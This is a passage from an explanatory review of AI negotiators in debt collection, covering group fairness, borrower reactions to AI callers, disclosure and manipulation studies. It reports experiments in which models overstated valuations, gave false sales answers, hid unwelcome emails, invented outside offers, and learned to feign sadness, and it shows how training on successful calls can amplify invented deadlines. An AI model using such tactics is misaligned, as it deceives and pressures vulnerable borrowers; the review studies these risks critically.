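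Instructions can also make a large difference. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put AI sellers in a market where customers could not judge what service they needed. With no stated objective, the sellers planned to provide the cheap service and charge the high price, as they did when told to look after themselves. Telling them to care about customers' interests ended the fraud, and making them liable stopped them from providing less service than customers needed. The customers were also LLMs, and false claims to real borrowers raise separate problems. Still, a lender should not assume that a model will treat borrowers fairly without instructions to do so.

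### Whether some groups get worse terms

None of the experiments described here tests whether an AI negotiator offers different debt terms to people of different genders, races or ages. The closest evidence is mixed and concerns loan applications, advice and general tasks.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models applications that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In the lending cases, the models decided whether to approve a loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. Across 7,909 decisions about loans, jobs and medical care, the only consistent group effects were small ones in hiring.

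The effects were 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations, measured against how much a model's score varies when it is given the same case twice. Names suggesting White men received the lowest scores, the reverse of the usual finding in such studies. Three of the four models came from one company, and each case was a single decision with no bargaining, so the absence of a clear bias in the lending result is only mildly reassuring.

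Morla and colleagues also correct a mistake that could affect many claims of bias. With six groups, ordinary random variation alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest average about 2.25 times as large as the gap between any two runs. In an earlier draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and read it as substantial discrimination, when almost all of it was noise.

Other researchers have found clearer differences. Morla and colleagues describe work by Haim and colleagues in which names associated with Black women drew the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of request. They also cite a simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several AI agents scored credit applications together and produced bias that could not be traced to any one agent. Testing each component separately could therefore miss bias in systems that split the work between a planner, a judge and a negotiator.

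If borrowers ask a chatbot how much to request, its advice can affect the terms they get. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined what models from four companies tell people to ask for when negotiating a job offer. Its first study put 6,000 questions to the models, holding qualifications constant and stating whether the candidate was a man or a woman. The second used 80,000 questions in which the candidate's gender was only implied. According to the paper, the advice followed traditional gender roles. A borrower's agent with the same tendency could ask for less on behalf of some users before the lender's system had made any decision.

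Yang and Nyarko had an AI propose improvements to deals that people had already made. Men and women accepted the proposals at rates that did not detectably differ (93.0% and 91.8%). Each group had about 70 people, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Acceptance rates also don't measure how good the proposals were.

#### Dialect and the price of being misunderstood

The largest gap is between speakers of different dialects. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents working through tasks with Americans succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

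The study used general tasks, so it does not show that either group would get worse repayment terms. But an AI negotiator has to understand a borrower's hardship before it can respond to it. In the running example, a system that fails to notice a job loss offers $1,580 instead of $1,400. If it missed the job loss 11 percentage points more often for one group, 110 more of every 1,000 eligible borrowers in that group would overpay by $180. An offer engine would not prevent this, because it gets its facts from the LLM.

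#### Equal prices and equal treatment

Researchers can disagree about what counts as unequal terms even when they have complete records. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large American online lender and had access to all the information its pricing model used. That model was conventional underwriting software that did not talk to anyone, but the audit is the most direct evidence here about real consumer credit.

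The audit measured how profitable the loans were. If a lender charges one group more than its risk justifies, loans to that group should earn unusually high profits. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. By this test, the lender charged Black borrowers less for their risk than other groups, and women more for their risk than men.

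The lender could correct the errors by including race and gender in its risk model, but American fair lending law forbids that. The same conflict would arise if an AI negotiator estimated how much each borrower could pay. Its estimates could be less accurate for women or for men if it ignored gender, but using gender would mean deliberately treating otherwise identical borrowers differently.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests how well models set a separate price for each customer. It gives them only the customer's past choices, with no information about race, gender, location or income. This is a sensible precaution for a benchmark, but the results cannot show whether the models would treat groups differently if they had that information.

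Debt collectors often know a borrower's age and sex. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions to the collector began with both. Rerunning the 390 test cases with only those two details changed would show whether a model offers different terms, but the published results are averages over all borrowers.

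## How borrowers respond to a machine

The debt benchmarks used language models as borrowers, so they cannot show how people react when a machine asks them for money. The most detailed field evidence comes from a Chinese lender, whose customers repaid less when AI called them than when a person did. The lender's software was cruder than the AI negotiators of 2026. Whether the lower repayment was good or bad for borrowers is unclear, because the AI may have pressed them less, helped them less, or both.

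### Two experiments at a Chinese lender

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online company that makes unsecured loans, mostly to young people. The data cover debts that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022.

The company's AI was a voice system that predated the current generation of LLMs. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. It asked for payment within two hours and would extend the deadline only to the end of the day. If a borrower was in hospital, the script had it express sympathy and then ask for the money again. The script contained no hardship terms, so the experiments tested a system that demanded payment with almost no room to negotiate.

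The first experiment used a company rule that assigned callers by the size of the debt. AI callers permanently handled nearly all debts with up to 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at the 300-yuan line should come from the difference in callers. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

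The second was a randomised trial with 147,424 larger debts, all owed by borrowers who were late for the second time. AI called half of the borrowers through day 5, and human callers took over on day 6. Human callers handled the other half from the start.

The table shows how much of the overdue amount borrowers had repaid. The figures include late fees and give slightly less weight to later payments.

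| Days overdue | Small debts: AI throughout | Small debts: people from day 6 | Trial: AI, then people | Trial: people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

For small debts, the AI's shortfall peaked at about 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. In the trial, the shortfall reached 12 points by day 5. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but a gap of 0.8 points remained on day 30 and barely shrank over the next eleven months.

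The small-debt comparison is the less clean of the two because human callers phoned these borrowers two to four times as often as the AI did in the first 25 days and made more calls to "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues. On day 10, the share of calls that went to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the 300-yuan line than just below it.

The paper is also inconsistent about who made the early calls just above the line. It says in describing the design that AI handled about 80% of those cases on day 2, but later gives the AI's share as 20%. The lower figure fits the results better. If AI had handled 80% of the cases, the human callers handling the rest would have needed to collect 19 points more than the AI to produce that day's gap of 3.8 points, whereas the gap on day 2 of the trial was 8.8 points.

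The trial gives stronger evidence that the caller mattered. The gap between human and AI callers was already large on day 2, when calls to emergency contacts were very rare. From April 2022 the company made no such calls before day 5, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less than humans through day 4. The gap had been 13.3 points before the change, so calls to emergency contacts probably explain some of the human advantage, but not most of it.

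#### Why the gap lasted

Borrowers whom AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. In the trial, 62.7% of them missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of the other group. A year later the difference was still 1.3 percentage points. Choi and colleagues suggest that contact with AI alienated borrowers from the company. They found that the early losses from less effective human callers, such as new employees, disappeared within days. But even those callers did much better than the AI, so the comparison cannot show that a machine does more lasting damage than an equally ineffective person would.

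The company's rules may explain part of why the difference lasted a year. Borrowers who fell behind again usually got the same kind of first caller as before, so the AI group kept hearing from AI. Repeated AI calls cannot explain why more of that group missed the next payment.

### Promises to a machine

Both kinds of caller tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. The next table covers the first call each borrower answered on day 2 of the trial.

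| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of call | 28 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid that day after promising | 34% | 54% |
| Paid that day without promising | 22% | 28% |

About the same share of AI and human calls ended within ten seconds, so borrowers did not simply hang up on the AI. But they were less likely to promise to pay when speaking to it, and their promises were a weaker predictor of payment. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who did not, compared with a difference of 13 points on AI calls.

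The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. This should have made promises made to the AI look more reliable on the day of the call, but borrowers kept fewer of them.

The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts with a recorded promise and found a real one in 84. If the other borrowers paid as often as people who made no promise, excluding them raises the share of promises kept the same day from 34% to about 37%, still far below 54%.

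Choi and colleagues think that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. Another possible explanation is that the AI could hold only a limited conversation. A human caller could ask why someone was late and agree on payment the next day, so the borrower may have made a more realistic promise.

### What lower repayment means for the borrower

The study measured how much money the lender collected, but not whether borrowers skipped rent, took out another loan or felt harassed, so it cannot show which caller treated them better.

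Suppose two people each pay 1,000 yuan after a call from a human but would have ignored a call from the AI. The first had the money but had forgotten the bill, so the call saved them late fees and perhaps a bad credit record. The second borrowed the money from a sister who needed it for food. The two payments count equally as successes for the human caller.

The short delays in the trial cost borrowers little. On 1,000 yuan, late fees and extra interest came to about 1.7 yuan a day, so paying five days later cost less than 9 yuan. The results for small debts are more worrying. After 90 days, the company treated borrowers as having defaulted, reported them to credit agencies and refused them further loans. By then, borrowers in the AI-only group, who owed $42 or less, had repaid 80.0% of what was overdue, compared with 86.4% for those who owed slightly more. If some of those who hadn't paid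 could easily have done so, the AI's weaker persuasion left them with a damaged credit record over a small debt.

For small debts, the long-run gap between what borrowers repaid the AI and what they repaid people was largest among those with low credit scores. Borrowers with high scores eventually repaid the AI almost as much. Choi and colleagues suggest that high-score borrowers mainly need reminders, while low-score borrowers need persuasion because repaying is harder for them. But low-score borrowers are the most likely to agree to a payment they cannot afford, so closing the gap would be a poor goal for an AI negotiator unless the lender also checked what borrowers could afford.

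### What newer systems show

The company upgraded its AI five times during the study. The improvements between the first and fourth versions raised repayments by 3 points over the first five days. But the AI still did much worse than people, and the upgrades did not measurably reduce the later losses.

Current LLMs can hold much better conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank has tested one with customers who were behind on personal loans. The LLM works out offers for different instalment plans and guides the customer through them. To measure satisfaction, the bank asked customers after a conversation how likely they were to recommend the service. The best version scored 40 points higher than the system it was tested against, but 23.6 points lower than expert human staff. In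 the bank's four other uses of AI, such as tracking card deliveries, the gap with human staff was between 1.1 and 10 points.

That comparison was not randomised. The AI hands over conversations it cannot manage, so staff may get harder cases, which would make their higher score more impressive. But customers may also rate staff highly because they are relieved to reach a person. Gupta and colleagues, who built the system at the bank, do not report how much borrowers repaid.

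Companies that sell these systems report better results. Parloa's *Debt collection* advertises 29.4% more payment commitments with its LLM agents. But counting commitments is not enough, because the Chinese experiments show that borrowers may keep fewer of the promises they make to a machine.

Newer voice AI has done well in at least one large field experiment outside debt collection. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Better technology may also close some of the gap in debt collection. But job applicants have a reason to cooperate, while a late borrower may want the call to end.

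### Whether borrowers feel less judged

Supporters of AI negotiators argue that some people will discuss hardship more readily with a machine. The European study behind that claim, *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), recruited 3,514 people in eleven countries through online work platforms. Each participant read the script of a phone call about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones, in which the collector was either a person or an AI. Both versions ended with an instalment plan of about €20 a month.

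The percentages below come from the researchers' statistical model. The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, divided by how much individual ratings typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Human collector | AI collector | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt stigmatised | 19% | 11% | 0.32 |
| Thought the process was fair | 90% | 87% | 0.12 |
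| Trusted the information | 85% | 84% | 0.00 |
| Felt the collector showed empathy | 79% | 75% | 0.12 |

The difference in stigma was the largest, and it grew with age. But the scripts differed in more than who was speaking. The human collector told the borrower that "it would have been better if you had contacted us earlier", while the AI thanked them for being honest. Participants also imagined waiting ten minutes for the person and ten seconds for the AI. Some of the stigma may therefore have come from the wait or from the reproach, which a human collector could also leave out.

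Participants in both groups were equally willing to pay. Those who read the human script were more likely to say the call would encourage them to seek a solution earlier next time. This counts against the idea that less shame leads people to ask for help sooner, though no participant had to make a real call or admit to a real debt.

Two of the three researchers have a commercial interest in the findings. Stricker is the founder and chief executive of PAIR Finance, the Berlin debt collection company that commissioned the study, and Clajus works there. Goetze works at Fresenius University of Applied Sciences in Hamburg.

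PAIR Finance's press release *Europe-wide study* (2026) also makes the effect sound larger. It states that 61% of participants felt judged after a human conversation and 39% after one with AI. These figures add up to 100, as do the release's figures for trust and for empathy, so they probably show how the people who felt judged were divided between the two groups, not how many people in each group felt judged.

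In a survey by Intrum, another debt collector, 30% of consumers expected to speak more frankly about money to a machine than to a human, according to the company's *How AI and machine learning are transforming debt collection*. A lender could offer those people a machine without assuming that everyone else wants one.

### The cost of saying it is a machine

A firm may lose money by telling people they are talking to AI. In a 2019 experiment, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a person or a chatbot, offering to renew a loan on attractive terms. As they report in *Machines vs. Humans*, the chatbot sold as well as skilled employees when it did not disclose that it was a machine. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by 79.7%. If 20 out of 100 customers would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, only about 4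 would have bought from the disclosed one.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter with it and judged it less knowledgeable and empathetic than customers who didn't know, although the software was the same. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

Disclosing that a caller is a machine could affect debt collection quite differently from sales, because a borrower still owes the money after hanging up. Most borrowers in the Chinese trial could probably tell from the voice that the caller was a machine. The share who paid on the day of their first answered call was about 40% lower with AI than with a person. That gap reflects both borrowers' reactions to a machine and the AI's weaker conversation, so disclosure alone may have had a smaller effect.

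In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues describe two randomised trials they ran with a loan collection firm, in which borrowers were not told they were dealing with AI. The AI outperformed employees by 49% to 94% when its instructions suited the borrower, which meant showing positive emotions to people who were slightly late and negative emotions to people who were repeatedly late. It did worse than employees when its instructions were unsuitable, because it followed them without exception.

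These results fit the idea that borrowers pay less when they know the caller is a machine, but they do not prove it. The AI that Fang and colleagues tested also had different instructions about emotion from the AI in the Chinese study. A direct test would use the same AI for every borrower and tell a randomly chosen half that it is a machine.

Disclosure hurts the firm's results but may not hurt the borrower. The undisclosed AI had a larger advantage when it showed negative emotions, possibly because they made people uncomfortable. A borrower who knows that no person is annoyed with them may find it easier to refuse a payment they cannot afford. Where the law allows it, disclosing late in the call would protect the firm's results, but the borrower might already have agreed to pay by then.

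People may react less badly to AI as they get used to it, as customers with prior experience did in 2019. But Choi and colleagues suggest that once people cannot tell AI from human callers, they may assume that every caller is a machine and become less cooperative with human callers too.

### Borrowers who exploit the machine

The simplest way to exploit an AI collector is to make a promise and break it. In the Chinese company's script, the AI responded to a promise by saying that it had suspended collection for the time being. When it called back the same day, it waited about three and a half hours on average, compared with about an hour and a half for a typical human caller. A false promise to the AI therefore delayed the next call by roughly two more hours. About two-thirds of the people who promised the AI they would pay did not do so that day, but many of them may have meant to and lacked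 the money.

Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect more deliberate deception. Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt little guilt about exploiting machines, and others in which consumers behaved less ethically with AI because they expected to feel less guilty. The Chinese AI could not offer discounts, so borrowers could gain little from it except time. Borrowers have a much stronger reason to lie to a system that can reduce their debt.

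Suppose a lender has 1,000 late borrowers, of whom 100 have lost their jobs and qualify for the $600 discount in the running example. Only 50 of them mention the job loss. Another 100 borrowers falsely claim to have lost their jobs. If the AI accepts every claim, the lender gives up $90,000, and $60,000 of it goes to people who lied.

The lender may respond by asking for a letter from the former employer. The false claims stop, but 20 of the 50 honest borrowers cannot get a letter in time and lose a discount they were entitled to. Now only 30 of the 100 people who qualify receive it.

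Confident borrowers may also get better terms without lying, by refusing the first offer and asking again. The larger discounts that confrontational borrowers received in DebtBench suggest this. An offer engine that gives the same terms to everyone in the same circumstances would remove that advantage.

Feeling less guilt towards a machine may also help timid borrowers, who might tell it that they cannot pay when they would be too embarrassed to refuse a person. Some of the Chinese borrowers who made no promise to the AI may have avoided making one they could not have kept. Among small debts, the lasting shortfall was greatest for people with low credit scores, but in the trial it was greatest for people with high scores, so it is unclear from the credit-score results who gained most.

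A lender can make lying harder without shutting out people who need help. It could ask every borrower whether they have lost work, which would reach the 50 who never mentioned it, and accept as proof a bank statement showing that their wages had stopped. It could also grant a short pause before asking for proof, so that borrowers who had lost a job would have time to find the documents and those who lied would gain only a few weeks.

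## Whether AI negotiators manipulate

Language models sometimes use manipulative tactics in experiments, even when nobody has told them to. How often they do it depends heavily on the task and the instructions. The debt experiments described here used simulated borrowers, and the one large experiment with people concerned investments, politics and health, so none of them shows how often manipulation occurs in real debt calls.

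### Seven tactics in a debt conversation

The borrower in the running example owes $2,000, has lost their job and qualifies under the lender's policy to settle for $1,400. An AI negotiator could manipulate this borrower in at least seven ways.

| Tactic | Example | When it would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Invented deadline | "I can only hold $1,580 until six o'clock," when the offer stands all month | The offer really ends then |
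| False statement about consequences | "You could be arrested for this" | The lender describes a step it can and probably will take |
| False claim that no better offer exists | "$1,580 is the lowest we go" | The borrower qualifies for nothing lower |
| Shaming | "Most people your age manage to pay their bills" | Never, because it gives no reason to pay |
| Feigned sympathy to obtain a promise | "I've been there myself, so promise me $300 by Friday" | The system is kind without inventing a past or asking for anything in return |
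| Withheld hardship options | The borrower mentions the lost job, and the system discusses only instalments | The system lists every option the borrower qualifies for |
| Wearing a person down | The system asks for money a sixth time after the borrower has explained there is none | Something has changed since the last request |

Withheld options are the hardest of these to spot, because every sentence in the transcript can be true.

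### Where persuasion ends

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh both. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Coercion differs from both because it takes options away.

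On this view, manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails. DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), puts more weight on the result and describes manipulation as tricking people into "harmful choices". The first definition is more practical for debt, because a reviewer can check on the day of the call whether a claimed deadline is real, but may not learn for months whether the payment did any harm.

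Some cases are hard under either definition. Suppose the lender really withdraws its $1,580 offer at midnight, but only because hurried borrowers accept more often. The system's statement about the deadline is true. But the deadline exists to stop the borrower from thinking or calling a debt adviser, so it is manipulative in much the same way as an invented one. A two-week deadline would be much easier to defend.

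"This is the lowest I can offer" can also mislead borrowers when an offer engine releases one offer at a time. The LLM may have received only the $1,580 figure and so be unable to offer less, but the borrower will take the sentence to mean that the lender won't accept less, which is false. The firm could avoid this by having the system call $1,580 the current offer.

Accurate statistics can also mislead. Hearing that "nine in ten customers finish this plan" may help some borrowers, but it is of little use to an unemployed borrower if nearly all of those customers had jobs.

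Sympathy is probably the hardest case to judge. "I'm sorry to hear about your job" is ordinary courtesy, whether or not the software feels anything. *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts sympathy as false when no meaningful concession comes with it. That rule applies to a collector who offers kind words instead of help, but also to one who has already offered the best terms available and is still being kind.

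One test in such cases is whether the tactic would still work if the borrower knew why the system was using it. A system could explain that it slowed down because the borrower sounded upset, but a midnight deadline set to keep the borrower from getting advice would stop working if the borrower knew its purpose.

### How often models try

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek labels may be wrong, because the paper's appendix gives the technical names of older versions for both.

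The study varied the instructions, the incentive and the difficulty of the model's task. The instructions ranged from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation, and the incentive ranged from none to a large one. The difficulty depended, for example, on whether the model had to sell a good product or a defective one.

| Task | What the researchers measured | What changed it most |
|---|---|---|
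| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | The penalty for lying |
| Shared fund | Holding back money from a common pool | The instructions |
| Sorting email | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic | The instructions |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer | How defective the product was |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | What the jurors already believed |
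| Committee | Overrating a favoured candidate | How weak the candidate was |

A model that manipulated a lot in one task did not reliably manipulate in another. Across the first five tasks the researchers designed, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in the debate task manipulated least in the sales task. Six models are too few for precise rankings, but a lender would be unwise to choose a model for debt collection because it scored well on honesty in a different task.

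In the bargaining task, two copies of the same model, each with a private valuation, divided 100 tokens. After three rounds of discussion, each copy stated a valuation, and the software split the tokens in proportion to the stated figures. If the true valuations were 1 and 100, the low-value player would get about one token by being honest and 50 by claiming 100.

Llama overstated its valuation in 9.5% of cases and Claude in 11.9%, and the other four models did so more often. Only 6% of Claude's overstatements exceeded 200 points, compared with 76% to 100% for the other models that reason before answering.

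The researchers also set the expected penalty for a misstatement at 0, 80 or 250. At 250, the penalty always exceeded the gain from lying, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama, the only non-reasoning model, barely changed its behaviour.

We cannot assume these rates apply to debt calls. Bluffing about how much you value something is common in bargaining, and some of the instructions called it "a legitimate negotiation tactic". Falsely telling a borrower that no hardship plan exists is much more serious, and a model might be less likely to do it.

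Two of the other tasks are closer to debt collection. In one, a sales task, a buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the models more often gave false or misleading answers when the truth would have ruined the sale. An AI negotiator is in a similar position when a borrower asks whether a lower settlement is available.

In the email task, each model sorted a manager's inbox after learning that the company did not welcome messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. When the instructions permitted hiding those messages, four of the six models did so, and they mishandled important messages on that topic at a rate 25 to 72 percentage points higher than other important messages. Claude hid almost none, as did GPT-5.5 when it had explicit permission. Llama's rate was still about 20 points higher for the unwelcome topic when its instructions forbade treating that topic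 differently. A collector that leaves out hardship plans because they reduce recoveries would be doing much the same thing.

#### Invented outside offers

In the house-price negotiations run by Shah and colleagues, some models claimed to have alternatives that did not exist, such as another interested buyer. OpenAI's o4-mini did this in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. This comparison used 100 negotiations per model, so differences this small could be due to chance. The models were also small ones from 2024 and 2025 that stronger systems have since replaced.

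The tactic was more common when the researchers removed details of the house and nearby sales. A model with few facts to argue from may be more likely to invent them. In debt collection, the equivalent lie would be that a law firm is waiting to take over the case. If missing facts are the cause, a lender could reduce the risk by giving its system the full account record and a list of the steps the lender would really take after a missed payment.

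### How often it works on people

A model can use manipulative tactics often without changing anyone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics and, separately, whether it changed people's minds, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

The finance studies had 3,309 participants, who believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one of the funds. The others chatted with the AI, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. The AI also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent information for them.

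The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Result | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to favouring the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Already favoured it, or was neutral, and moved much further towards it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of a small cash bonus on the choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

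The AI clearly influenced people's choices, but instructing it to manipulate them added much less. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only in the second row, and no group differed significantly from another in the last row.

The study does not show how much of the AI's influence came from manipulation. A conversation may hold people's attention better than a set of cards, and participants could ask the AI questions. Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal, so a third version that honestly set out the merits of both funds would have given a better comparison.

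The researchers used another language model to count manipulative tactics, and did so only in the political studies. When told to manipulate, the AI used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies. When it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, it did so in 8.8%. Yet the results were almost the same. Among people who started out neutral or on the AI's side, 56% moved much further towards its position in the group whose AI was told to manipulate, and 55% did in the other group. About 15% of each group agreed to donate part of their payment to a related cause.

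Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on other sources or blamed another group. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

In the health studies, 3,189 people could give up some of their payment for a trial of a food supplement, which was the closest thing to a purchase. Between 10% and 11% did so in every group, with no significant difference between groups. Success in selling an investment strategy therefore did not carry over to selling a supplement.

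Participants in the finance studies did not seem to notice the manipulation. Asked whether the AI's main priority was to help them make the best decision, they gave an average rating of 3.82 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate them and 3.80 when it did not. A lender that relied on customer surveys could therefore miss manipulation.

Borrowers could be easier or harder to influence than the participants were. They know that a collector wants their money, whereas the participants thought they were testing a helpful product, so borrowers may be more suspicious. But a borrower behind on rent is under far more strain than someone who could lose 50 cents of a bonus. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The eight tactics also exclude withholding options and wearing people down, both of which matter in debt collection.

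### Agents that choose emotions for effect

Some researchers have built debt collection agents that use emotion as a bargaining tool. *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a creditor's agent that can appear happy, surprised, angry, sad, disgusted, fearful or neutral.

A seven-by-seven table controls which emotion the agent displays. Each row corresponds to a current emotion and gives the probability of each possible next one. At the start, a neutral agent has a 20% chance of staying neutral and a 15% chance of switching to sadness. On each turn, the software draws the next emotion from the table and instructs the LLM to write its message in that tone.

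The software then improves the table by trial and error. It makes 20 slightly different versions, runs negotiations with them and scores the results. A statistical model uses the scores to predict which versions are promising, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. The text describes the score for a successful negotiation roughly as follows:

*score* = −*α* × *days until repayment* × log(*number of turns*)

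Here *α* is a scaling constant, and a failed negotiation gets a fixed penalty. The paper's printed equation divides by the number of days instead of multiplying by it, which is probably a mistake because it would reward slower repayment. Neither version has a term for whether the debtor can afford the plan or whether the agent's messages are true.

In one pairing of models, the chance that a neutral agent would turn sad rose from 15% to 96%. Long and colleagues suggest the agent did this "potentially to elicit sympathy". The agreed repayment time in that pairing fell from 10.4 to 1.4 times the creditor's target, so with a 30-day target, the debtor would have 42 days to pay instead of 312.

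Emotional displays alone did not produce such gains. In another pairing, the agent with the untrained table agreed to repayment periods 10.2 times the target, slightly worse than the 8.3 times for an agent with no emotional instructions. After training, it agreed to periods 1.7 times the target. The improvement came from finding which displays made the other side pay sooner. But the debtors were language models, and the 100 invented cases were business debts of $20,000 to $50,000, so these figures do not show how a person would react.

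#### The case for it

Long and colleagues present the design as a defence against debtors' agents that fake anger or despair to win undeserved concessions. They argue that this tactic could work because LLMs learn from human conversation to respond to distress, and that a creditor's agent therefore needs its own emotional strategy. They also cite a study of real collection calls in which evoking happiness or fear shortened repayment times, while provoking anger lengthened them.

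The EmoDebt results give this argument little support. The paper describes the debtors as having no emotional strategy, although another passage mentions testing seven such strategies. If that description is right, the creditor's agent made its gains against debtors who were not trying to manipulate it.

EQ-Negotiator, a related system from the same group, negotiated with debtors who threatened, cheated or refused to engage. It relies on a table of payoffs that favours friendly exchanges, and switches to a more complex method when the debtor's mood stays negative. GPT-5 counted instances of questionable conduct in transcripts of negotiations with emotional debtors, and the counts are given as averages per negotiation.

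| Creditor's agent | Manipulative language | False empathy | Psychological pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini with EQ-Negotiator | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-7B alone | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-7B with EQ-Negotiator | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

Every count of manipulative language fell with EQ-Negotiator, so an emotional strategy need not make an agent more manipulative. For the small DeepSeek model, however, much of the fall may come from shorter conversations. Its manipulative language fell by 32%, but its negotiations with emotional debtors also took about 28% fewer rounds. GPT-4o-mini's manipulative language fell by 22% while its negotiations became only about 8% shorter, which is better evidence that the strategy reduced manipulation.

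#### Whether it can be fair

EmoDebt as designed cannot reliably deal fairly with a borrower. An agent that expresses sadness because sadness brings in money faster is using the borrower's sympathy without giving a true or relevant reason to pay. Disclosing that the agent is a machine would help, but people may respond to a sad voice even when they know software produced it. A cruel or dishonest message would also score higher if it shortened the repayment time. Long and colleagues acknowledge the risk of emotional manipulation and the difficulty of explaining what the agent has learned.

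A different version of EmoDebt might be fair. A lender could limit the system to calm and courteous tones, and score it on whether borrowers understood their options and finished their plans. The lender could also fix the terms before the conversation began, so that no display of emotion could change them. This version would give up much of the advantage that EmoDebt is trained to find.

Keeping that advantage is tempting. In the field trials by Fang and colleagues described earlier, an AI outperformed human collectors when its emotional instructions suited the borrower, and some of those instructions called for negative emotions.

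### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A firm can end up with a manipulative system without writing dishonest instructions. An LLM's wording varies from call to call, and occasionally it will say something false. If the firm trains the system on its most successful calls, the training can reinforce any falsehoods in them.

Suppose the system invents a deadline in 2% of calls. Borrowers agree to pay in 50% of those calls and in 40% of the others. The firm keeps the successful calls and trains the next version to imitate them. If *q* is the share of calls with an invented deadline, the share in the next version is:

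*next share* = 0.5*q* ÷ (0.5*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*))

The first round raises the share only from 2% to about 2.5%, which a reviewer could easily overlook, but the share reaches 16% after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. Nobody asked for deadlines, and the engineers may know only that collections have improved.

The same process removes tactics that fail. If shaming lowered the success rate to 35%, the system would gradually stop using it. Training on collections could therefore make a system both politer and more deceptive. This is worrying because borrowers can recognise and complain about rudeness much more easily than deception.

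A firm that never trains the model also selects for whatever works when it compares scripts by how much they collect or chooses suppliers by their recovery rates.

Of these experiments, EmoDebt comes closest to demonstrating that AI negotiators manipulate. Its designers did not tell the agent to seek sympathy, but after training for fast repayment it nearly always turned to expressing sadness. *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) provides further evidence from a simulated emergency, in which a rescue robot negotiated waiting times with injured survivors who pressured it. GPT-5 again judged the transcripts.

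| How the robot chose its emotions | Manipulation rate with GPT-4o-mini | With the small Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| From a table of payoffs | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| By learning from rewards | 56.3% | 71.8% |
| By what fitted the conversation | 42.4% | 53.6% |
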